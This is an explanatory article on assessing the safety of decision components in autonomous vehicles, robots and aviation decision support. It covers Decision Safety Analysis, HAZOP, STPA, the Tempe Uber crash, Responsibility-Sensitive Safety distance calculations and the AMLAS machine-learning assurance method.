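# Assessing the safety of AI decision components in autonomous systems and operator decision support

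## What a decision component is and what its safety assessment must show

An autonomous system can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and insulin pumps that adjust their own dose. Each contains a decision component, which selects an action based on information about the situation. Decision support tools for pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators contain similar components, but these only recommend an action and the human decides. A safety assessment of a decision component identifies which of its choices could lead to harm, estimates how often it is likely to make them, and gives grounds for believing these findings.

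*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites driverless railways, such as London's Docklands Light Railway, as earlier autonomous systems with good safety records. Barriers keep people off the tracks, and signals control the traffic. Newer systems work on public roads and beside factory workers, where the surroundings change quickly, the sensors detect only part of them, and the goal is not fully specified. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the missing details on the way. A driverless car must do this without a human's general understanding of the world, which McDermid and colleagues regard as the most fundamental difficulty in assuring such systems.

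### Sensing, understanding, deciding, acting

McDermid and colleagues model an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps. Sensing produces measurements, such as air pressure from a barometer. Understanding derives more abstract properties from the measurements, such as altitude from air pressure, corrected for temperature and weather. The measured and derived properties together make up the system's world model. Deciding selects a course of action based on that model, and acting carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, or the system's place in them, the sensors register the change, and the cycle repeats. The system's belief state is what it takes to be true at a given moment, which may differ from what is true.

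*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a mobile robot that meets an object in its path to distinguish understanding from deciding. Detecting the object is understanding. The robot then decides whether to continue at the same speed, slow down, steer around the object, or stop and wait. If it fails to detect the object, it may hit it after making a choice that would have been sensible in an empty corridor. It can also detect the object correctly and still hit it by choosing to continue. An engineer who wants to prevent the collision has to know which of these happened, because better sensors will not correct a bad choice.

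Leaving things as they are also counts as a decision. Hawkins and colleagues note that, in a medical device, classifying the patient's vital signs is understanding, and choosing whether to increase the medication is the decision. Deciding not to increase it can harm the patient by delaying treatment.

### Kinds of decision component

A component's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action. Developers can obtain a policy in several ways, and the most direct is to write it. For example, the Intelligent Driver Model, a common tool in driving research, adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. People can read such a rule and often prove things about it. A less direct way is to use an optimiser, which generates many candidate paths, scores each with a cost function that might penalise closeness to other cars, and picks the best. *Perfect Prediction or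 Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), a study of planning for driverless cars, groups such an optimiser with the rule-based methods.

Other policies are learned through training. Imitation learning adjusts a neural network until its choices resemble those of an expert, such as a human driver, in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions, often in a simulator, and each outcome produces a numerical reward or penalty. Training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward. Designers convey their intentions through the recordings in imitation learning and through the reward in reinforcement learning.

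Large models take in several steps of the cycle at once. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, survey models that receive camera images, the car's own speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and that produce a driving action. They write the general form as

*a* = *H*(*F*(*x*))

where *x* is the combined input, *F* is a large model that processes images and text, and *H* is a further part that converts its internal representation into an action *a*. The action may be a list of points for the car to pass through, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. In some designs one model does all the work. In others, which Hu and colleagues call dual-system, the large model deliberates slowly and hands guidance to a separate planner, which computes the path and can enforce physical limits.

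Large models are attractive because older designs pass information through a chain of separate modules, and an error in perception grows from one module to the next. But the chain let an assessor inspect the system between understanding and deciding, and a single model has no obvious point at which to do this. Many real systems are mixtures, with conventional software in some steps and learned networks in others.

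### From advice to automatic action

The same component can be harmless or dangerous depending on what happens to its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore classifies AI applications by how they share authority with the human end user. Its March 2024 guidance divides Levels 1 to 3 into the six sub-levels below. Level 0 comes from a summary EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of civil aviation authorities.

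| Level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction |
| 1A | Organises or predicts information for the user | Full |
| 1B | Supports a choice, e.g. suggests a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends | Full |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically under direction, e.g. continues an automatic landing that the pilot can break off | Full |
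| 2B | Shares tasks and some decisions, e.g. a virtual co-pilot | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, e.g. flies a fleet of drones while an operator can end a flight after an alert | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None |

Decision components first appear at Level 1B. Moving from 1B to 2A may need very little new software, because a program that works out whether an aircraft should land or go around can either display the answer or carry it out, but the assessment changes far more. At 1B a bad recommendation does harm only if the pilot follows it, so the assessor has to study the pilot as well. At 2A the aircraft is already acting on the decision while the pilot considers whether to intervene, and by 3B nobody is there to intervene. An application takes the level of its highest capability, even if it often runs at a lower one, and an applicant in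 doubt should assume the higher level. The 2024 guidance stops at Level 2, but a draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends it to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

### Hazard, risk, evidence and the safety case

A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that aviation engineers use "failure condition" to mean much the same thing. Risk combines the likelihood of a failure with the severity of its consequences. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, adds exposure, because a risk that an operator can accept for a handful of vehicles over a short period may be unacceptable for thousands over years.

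In aviation, the permitted probability of a failure falls as its consequences get worse. For a failure condition of minor severity, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, Pai gives the permitted average probability as 10⁻³ per flight hour, or once in a thousand hours. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical systems must meet a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous running, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this.

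A safety figure is meaningful only for a stated operating domain, which is the set of conditions of place, weather, traffic and task for which the developer claims safety. Developers need to define this domain carefully. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose domain includes "doors", which is too coarse because some sensors cannot detect a door made of translucent material. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, "people" may also be too coarse, since children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

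Evidence is anything that bears on whether a system is safe. Some concerns the development process, and some comes from testing the finished product or using it in service. Dstl also asks for negative evidence, and says that assessors who have found none probably have not looked hard enough. A safety case is the structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For a decision component, the argument has to cover which choices could cause harm, how often the component makes them across the whole operating domain, and what happens when it makes one or the system leaves that domain.

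### Where conventional software assurance falls short

Aviation regulators have long certified software without an estimate of how often it fails. Hardware fails at random, so engineers set a numerical limit on its failure rate. Software does not wear out, and its errors are present from the start. Pai explains that aviation guidelines therefore require rigour in finding and correcting development errors, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe.

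Much of that rigour consists of tracing each requirement through to code and tests. For example, developers turn the broad requirement that a vehicle must be able to stop in time into a more precise one about the minimum gap at each speed. They then link the precise requirement to particular lines of code and to tests of those lines. Reviewers can follow these links in either direction.

A learned policy breaks the link between a requirement and the code that implements it. The code mostly multiplies numbers together, and the behaviour lies in the parameters, often millions of them, that training has set. Nobody can point to the parameter that meets a particular requirement. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) locates the intended behaviour in the data sets instead, which makes it harder to trace back to a requirement. Dstl likewise treats training data as a partial expression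 of requirements. Many examples of vehicles slowing near obstacles amount to an instruction to do the same, but they do not specify what to do about an obstacle unlike any in the examples. Written rules and optimisers avoid this problem, although they too can be given vague goals.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements on data it has not seen. This work is needed because people cannot easily predict how a network will respond to a new input, even though a network with fixed parameters always gives the same response to the same input. EASA therefore prefers to speak of unpredictability. Pai infers from this repeatability that errors are systematic, so an input that produces a wrong response will produce it every time. A test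 finds the error only if it includes that input or one much like it, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, notes that no finite test set can certify correctness across a very large range of inputs.

Hawkins and colleagues observe that conventional systems also usually had a human operator to deal with events the designers had not foreseen. An autonomous system has to handle such events itself. Keeping a person nearby only partly solves this problem, because operators may trust the output too much or too little. EASA's 2026 conference paper warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

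### Why average accuracy does not measure safety

Developers usually report how often a model is right on a set of test cases. Pai shows how to read such a number as a probability of failure:

P(failure) = the sum of P(*x*) over every input *x* that gets a wrong response

where P(*x*) is how often the input occurs in use. Two things follow from the formula. The result depends on the mix of situations, so a figure from quiet roads does not carry over to busy ones. And every wrong response counts the same, whether the robot stops for a shadow or drives into a child.

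Rare dangers have little effect on an average of this kind. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested whether existing models could distinguish a robot's safety failures from non-failures. RoboBrain2.5 classified every non-failure correctly but only 1.6% of failures. If a robot met 10,000 situations, of which 100 were failures, RoboBrain2.5 would be 99% accurate overall while missing about 98 of the failures. Another model, RoboBrain2.0-32B, recognised 85.6% of failures but only 35.6% of non-failures. In the same 10,000 situations, it would be 36% accurate and raise false alarms in almost two thirds of the non-failures. Neither model is much use as a safety filter, but ranking them by accuracy favours the one that misses far more failures.

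Sifakis distinguishes goals that a system reaches once, such as a destination, from goals that must hold continuously, such as safety. A car that makes ten decisions a second and gets 99.9% of them right makes a wrong one every 100 seconds on average. Most of these errors will be harmless, but nobody can tell from the percentage which ones are harmful.

Whether errors occur together can matter more than how often they occur. Pai analyses an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network examines twelve images in succession, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects one in enough of them. The safety analysis allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs, which Pai halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because an average flight passes two. Suppose, for illustration, that confirmation takes six images and that the network misses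 the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. If the network has the same 10% error rate because one sign in ten is too dirty or too badly lit to be detected in any image, the chance is one in ten, 500 times the allowance.

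## Finding the decisions that could cause harm and writing requirements for them

Analysts have to work out which choices are bad before they can estimate how often a decision component makes them. Stopping suddenly is right when a child runs into the road but dangerous on a clear motorway, so a list of forbidden actions is not enough. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) therefore examines each choice together with the situation in which the system makes it, using a procedure called Decision Safety Analysis. The SACE guidance from Hawkins and colleagues, revised in July 2026, uses essentially the same analysis and then derives requirements from the results.

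### The five steps of Decision Safety Analysis

The analyst starts by listing the relevant environment variables, which are the features of the surroundings that matter to a decision. Osborne and colleagues use the example of a passenger shuttle approaching a roundabout in the UK, where traffic already on the roundabout comes from the right. A cyclist to the shuttle's right is relevant, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind it is not. The analyst takes the variables from the description of the operating domain, so anything the developer left out of that description will also be missing from the list.

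The analyst next breaks a task into steps and draws them as a flowchart to find the decision points and the options at each. Some steps are yes/no questions about the surroundings, such as whether there is an obstacle in the planned path. Others are decision points, where the system must choose between options. The options can involve only what the system controls, which for a vehicle means speed and direction. At the roundabout, the shuttle can either enter or stop and wait.

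In the third step, the analyst combines every option with every true state and every belief state. In the fourth, the analyst works out what would happen in each case. The roundabout has one variable and two options, which gives eight rows.

| Row | Cyclist to the right? | Belief state | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Cyclist | Enter | Hazardous: may hit the cyclist |
| 2 | Yes | Cyclist | Stop and wait | Safe |
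| 3 | Yes | No cyclist | Enter | Hazardous: may hit the cyclist |
| 4 | Yes | No cyclist | Stop and wait | Safe, but only by luck |
| 5 | No | Cyclist | Enter | Safe, but only by luck |
| 6 | No | Cyclist | Stop and wait | Possibly hazardous: a vehicle behind may hit the shuttle |
| 7 | No | No cyclist | Enter | Safe |
| 8 | No | No cyclist | Stop and wait | Possibly hazardous: a vehicle behind may hit the shuttle |

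Row 6 is a false alarm in which the shuttle stops for a cyclist who is not there. A driver behind who expected it to keep moving may run into it. Hawkins and colleagues rate this as less severe than hitting a cyclist, but it still belongs in the analysis. Rows 4 and 5 are easy to overlook because nobody gets hurt. A test that recorded only collisions would pass both, although in each case the shuttle's action was inconsistent with its own model of the road.

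Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings, and the decision it makes. For example, the shuttle is approaching a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right, and the shuttle enters. They leave out the belief state because it is only a possible cause. Rows 1 and 3 are therefore the same hazardous scenario with different causes, a bad choice in row 1 and a failure to detect the cyclist in row 3. Under the guidance, analysts also consider what would make the outcome worse. A low-speed collision with another car may cause only minor injuries, while the same collision with a cyclist may kill the cyclist, and a struck car can slide on ice into a fixed object.

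The table grows quickly. Each yes/no variable has two possible true values and two possible beliefs, so it multiplies the number of rows by four. With *n* variables and *k* options, one decision point needs

*k* × 4ⁿ rows.

Five yes/no variables and four options give 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 rows. Analysts can remove some rows as impossible; for instance, Hawkins and colleagues rule out a robot steering around an object it has not detected. But yes/no variables leave a lot out. A shuttle may detect the cyclist but misjudge the cyclist's speed, and the entry "cyclist present: yes" is the same whether or not the shuttle has the speed right.

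The fifth step is to find mitigations for the hazardous rows. Osborne and colleagues tried the whole procedure on small robots that deliver packages around a three-storey university building. In one hazardous scenario, a robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path and continues at its current speed. The resulting requirements included slowing to 0.25 metres per second near blind corners and having the building's management system enforce lower speeds there. That system can account for permanent blind corners but not temporary ones, such as one created by a bag left beside a desk, so the robots also need to detect a blocked view themselves, for example when a depth camera's range at that spot is shorter than usual.

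The analysis produced 32 safety requirements, three for the building management system and the rest for the robots. Osborne and colleagues had applied the analysis to only one robot system, in a building they could control, and they did not claim that it would work as well elsewhere. They had not yet tried it on several robots deciding at once, or on people and robots sharing a task.

### How HAZOP and STPA differ

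The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is one of the most common established methods for finding hazards. Analysts apply a set of guidewords to each element of a design to help them think of ways it could depart from what the designer intended. For a component that detects objects, "more" might suggest detecting two objects where there is one, and "other than" might suggest classifying a person as something else. Hawkins and colleagues propose extra guidewords for autonomous systems, including "intermittent", for a detection that comes and goes, and "erroneous but credible", for information that is wrong but looks plausible.

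Osborne and colleagues also ran a full HAZOP on the delivery robots for comparison. It ran to 834 lines and yielded no new requirements for the robots. They recommend using HAZOP selectively, after Decision Safety Analysis has shown which points in the flowchart can lead to a hazardous choice. The comparison is good evidence that Decision Safety Analysis saved work on these robots, but weaker evidence that it is complete, because the same team did both analyses and a hazard missed by both would not appear in the comparison.

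System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm to be prevented instead of from the parts of the design. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Name the losses that matter, such as loss of life, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what controls what and what feedback comes back. It can include people and organisations as well as machines.
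3. Examine each control action for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Build scenarios that explain why the unsafe action might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

For the third step, Thomas (2013) lists four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe command, give a suitable command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or apply it for too long. Thomas adds that accidents often happen when the controller's model of the process is wrong, which is the same idea as a mistaken belief state.

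The Mars Polar Lander shows why this approach looks for more than broken parts. As Leveson and Thomas describe, deploying the spacecraft's legs produced false signals in the sensors that detect touchdown. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensor noise was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. A HAZOP that used those requirements as the intended behaviour could easily have missed the problem.

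STPA also deals explicitly with timing. Entering a roundabout may be safe now but unsafe two seconds later, and the eight-row table has no column for this, so the analyst would have to add "enter late" as an option. Decision Safety Analysis makes it harder to forget a combination of truth and belief, such as the false alarm in row 6, so it could be useful to combine the two methods.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, with fewer resources. They are advocates of the method, and for some of the comparisons the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations without giving the results. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and give reviewers a way to find gaps. These goals suggest that the quality of an STPA still depends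 a good deal on who does it.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system recorded in the final seconds before the crash.

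| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static, outside the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, outside the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the SUV's path |
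| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it could not use several seconds of movement across the road to predict that she would keep crossing. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict any movement, it assumed that she would travel along a lane. When it classified her as unknown, it assumed that she was not moving. The designers had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. The system could still have predicted such a crossing from her observed speed, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept that classification.

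These were failures of understanding. In the roundabout table's terms, something was about to enter the vehicle's path, but the belief state showed the path as staying clear, and the vehicle continued.

From 1.2 seconds before impact the situation was different. The classification was still wrong, but the system had correctly determined that an object was in its path and that a collision was imminent. It did not brake, because of three features of the decision design:

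- **A one-second delay.** When avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking, the system suppressed its response for one second. During that time it checked whether the hazard was real, or the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.
- **A limit on braking.** The system would not brake harder than 7 m/s², although police tests found that the SUV could average about 9 m/s² on that road.
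- **No braking just to reduce the impact.** If braking within the limit could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually.

The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. The design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the operator was looking at her phone.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at a steady 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Removing the one-second delay while keeping this limit would have reduced the impact speed by much less. An analyst who examined each feature separately could have missed how they combined.

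Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. The NTSB concluded from simulations and track tests that the standard Volvo system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Decision Safety Analysis could have revealed the danger beforehand. Uber's operators had reported occasionally encountering people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered this. If an analyst had listed such a person as an environment variable, one row would have shown the person present, the belief state empty and the vehicle continuing. Another would have shown the person present and correctly detected. If the options had included "wait one second before braking", the outcome of that option would clearly have been hazardous.

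But the standard table would not have shown why the belief was wrong. It records a belief as true or false, while the system's belief changed repeatedly over four seconds. The HAZOP guideword "intermittent" fits that failure better, and the late braking fits STPA's "too late". Choosing the right variables and options is also much easier after a crash than before one.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only reduce the force of an impact. It also phased out the one-second delay. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019), but this is the company's own estimate for a crash it already knew about.

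### From a hazard to a testable requirement

The driving system in Tempe reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and much of its behaviour in the last second was what its designers had specified. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls this a problem of nominal safety, which concerns whether a vehicle makes safe decisions when its hardware and software are working correctly. Car makers' established standards cover functional safety, which concerns faults and bugs. A vehicle can meet those standards and still crash because its designers specified the wrong behaviour.

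Engineers turn each hazard into a requirement. Leveson and Thomas do this by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". They add a constraint in case the hazard still occurs. In this example, the violation must be detected and measures taken to prevent a collision. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* derives high-level requirements from unsafe control actions and more detailed ones from the scenarios that could cause them.

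Hawkins and colleagues recommend a fixed sentence structure to reduce ambiguity. A requirement triggered by an event takes the form "When [event], the [system] shall [response]". One that applies in a particular state begins with "While", and one for a failure or other unwanted event begins with "If". A requirement prompted by the Tempe crash might read: "When any object is in the vehicle's path, the vehicle shall begin braking within 0.3 seconds." The 0.3-second limit is illustrative, but a tester could measure whether the vehicle met it.

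At this level, a requirement should describe what the whole vehicle does, as seen from outside. "Keep the tracking history when the classification changes" is useful too, but it applies to one component and comes later. Hawkins and colleagues repeat the process at each level of the design, and have engineers explain why the detailed requirements together achieve the broader one. For instance, if the vehicle has 0.3 seconds to respond, the sensors, the decision component and the brakes have to share that time. If the decision component is a learned policy, its training data and tests also have to reflect the requirement.

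Some requirements sound precise but are not. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a requirement that an autonomous car "shall maintain sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front to react in time if that vehicle brakes suddenly. A tester cannot check this without knowing how much distance is sufficient.

### Calculating a safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving technology company Mobileye give a definition as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules based on the legal idea that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. The rules cover hitting others from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding accidents that others cause.

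The safe distance comes from the worst case that the rear car has to allow for. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The rear car takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. Let

- *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car
- *t* be the rear car's response time
- *a* be its greatest acceleration during that time
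- *b* be the least braking it will then apply
- *B* be the hardest braking assumed for the front car.

During the response time the rear car travels *vt* + ½*at*², and its speed rises to *v* + *at*. A car that brakes steadily from a given speed travels the square of that speed divided by twice its braking rate. The rear car therefore travels another (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* before it stops, and the front car travels *u*²/2*B*. The gap has to cover the difference:

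*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rule assumes that the front car brakes harder. Once the two cars are moving at the same speed, the front car slows more quickly and the gap only shrinks, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². Then

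*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different distances.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 63 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 68 m |

Assuming that the rear car can brake harder shortens the required gap the most, to 14 metres, which a developer would like because the car can then fit into ordinary traffic. But if the car follows at 14 metres and can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, in the worst case it hits the car in front at a closing speed of about 11.5 m/s (26 mph), despite keeping exactly the distance its requirement specified.

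The rule must also cover cases where another driver cuts in and the gap is suddenly too short. The rear car's response time starts at that moment, and until it ends the car must not exceed the permitted acceleration. The car must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Testers can check both parts of the rule from recorded speeds and distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that following the rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

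The proof depends on the assumptions, and the rule depends on a correct belief state. The rule would not have helped in the early seconds at Tempe, even if extended to pedestrians, because the system did not predict that the woman would enter its path.

### Who sets the assumptions, and what happens when requirements conflict

Engineers can measure some of the values in the formula, such as how well their own car brakes on a wet road, but not how hard an unknown car ahead will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that assuming a very high value covers more cases but produces extremely defensive driving. If the front car might stop instantly, the rear car must treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic cannot flow normally. They argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about others.

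*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which expresses RSS in formal logic, supports this view. It describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. A manufacturer that chose the values on its own would be deciding how much risk other road users should bear, and would have a commercial reason to prefer shorter gaps. Where no regulator has set the values, the developer still has to choose them. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to validate such assumptions and document them in the safety case, so that assessors can at least challenge them.

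Requirements can also conflict. Uber's one-second delay reduced the danger of braking for obstacles that were not there, but it also delayed braking for real ones. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that an insulin pump in intensive care should not unnecessarily distract nurses with alarms. But the pump also needs to alert them when a patient is in danger, and a setting that reduces false alarms may delay real ones. Even when each requirement is clearly written, someone has to compare the harms and decide how much of one is acceptable to prevent the other.

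Careful design can avoid some conflicts between requirements. Under RSS, a car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest, which satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time. They therefore make the car behind responsible for avoiding a collision.

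In other cases the developer can reduce what the system attempts. Hawkins and colleagues describe a reduced operating domain for a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors, in which it continues at low speed, using its short-range sensors, until it reaches a safe place. Stopping where it is would strand its passengers, and continuing at normal speed would risk a collision.

### What "sufficiently safe" leaves undecided

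All these choices depend on how safe the system has to be, and the guidance mostly leaves this open. The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of a professional network of safety engineers, publishes assurance objectives. One objective in the 2022 edition is that developers define acceptably safe behaviour for the system (SASWG, 2022). At that time, the group did not yet consider its objectives "proven through use". *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (SASWG, 2024), a newer edition, still uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and developers are expected to justify how they interpret them.

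SACE likewise assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. To show how difficult it is to define, Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation that asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Another proposal is to judge the car in specific scenarios instead of by its overall average, so that a good record on motorways could not make up for a poor one around cyclists.

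The choice of standard affects how an assessor counts the needless stop at the roundabout. RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes an accident, and under its rules a driver who hits the car ahead is normally responsible. From September 2016 until shortly before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. A standard based on blame would excuse the test vehicle in most of these 25 collisions, but a standard based on the number of crashes would count them all. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

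## Evidence from how the component was trained

Once developers have written safety requirements for a decision component, they need evidence that it meets them. For a learned component, part of this evidence is the training record, which covers where the data came from, what the designers rewarded, which versions they tried and how each one performed. Assessors can use the record to find weaknesses before anyone tests the component. If the driving recordings used for training include no heavy rain, for example, an assessor knows that training did not prepare the component for it.

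### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method with six stages that run alongside development. Each stage uses the results of earlier ones and ends with a written argument for the component's safety case.

| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
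| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the learned model, with evidence that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; separate data for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model, a development log and internal test results |
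| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a justification of the data used |
| 6. Deployment | The model, system safety requirements and realistic operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a component that detects stop signs for a driverless car. In scoping, the analysts decide that it must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. They write this requirement without reference to machine learning. In the second stage, they translate it, along with limits on false detections and position errors, into a single accuracy score that the model must reach, even in rain, fog, glare and other difficult conditions. Developers then train many candidate models and choose one, weighing missed signs against false detections and recording their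 reasons. If the chosen model fails verification, they return to an earlier stage.

The method depends on keeping the verification data away from the developers. If developers keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results, they gradually fit it to that test, and a pass is then little evidence of how the model will perform in new situations. The people who gather the verification data also deliberately include many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

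### Four properties of the data

Paterson and colleagues have developers write data requirements under four headings: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

Relevance is how well the data match the operating domain and the system. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in the UK, so the developers have to remove German signs that UK roads do not have. Accuracy is whether the data are correct, including the labels that people add. If a branch half hides a sign, the person labelling it must draw the box around the whole sign.

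Balance concerns whether there are enough examples of each kind. The German images contain too many speed limit signs and too few warnings about particular wild animals, so the developers discard some speed limit signs and merge the animal warnings into one class. Completeness concerns whether the data cover the conditions in the operating domain. The example lists six features, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign. Three have four levels and three have three, which gives 1,728 combinations, though some cannot occur. Heavy rain is scarce in the images, so the developers add synthetic examples.

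The same properties apply when a policy learns to choose actions from recorded driving, but accuracy is harder to judge than in recognizing stop signs, where each label is either right or wrong. Two good drivers at a roundabout may disagree about whether a gap is large enough to enter.

### What recordings of experts leave out

In imitation learning, the training data record what an expert did in the situations the expert encountered. Competent drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. The recordings may also omit the reason for an action. If a driver stopped for a pedestrian the cameras did not capture, the data include an example of stopping on an apparently empty road.

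More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough to train a policy by imitation alone to handle complex situations. They added artificial examples in which the car had moved off its path and had to return, and they penalised simulated collisions and leaving the road.

Small errors can also compound. A slight steering mistake puts the car in a position that the expert was rarely in, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task. A simplified calculation shows why. Let ε be the chance of a mistake in a familiar situation and *T* the number of decisions. If the policy always recovers at once, the expected number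 of mistakes is

ε*T*.

If it never recovers, every decision from the first mistake onwards is wrong. The chance that decision *t* is wrong is then 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and adding this up over the whole task gives approximately

ε*T*²/2 when ε*T* is small.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. With one mistake per thousand familiar situations, it would average 0.6 wrong decisions in that minute if it always recovered and about 149 if it never did. Real policies fall between these two cases.

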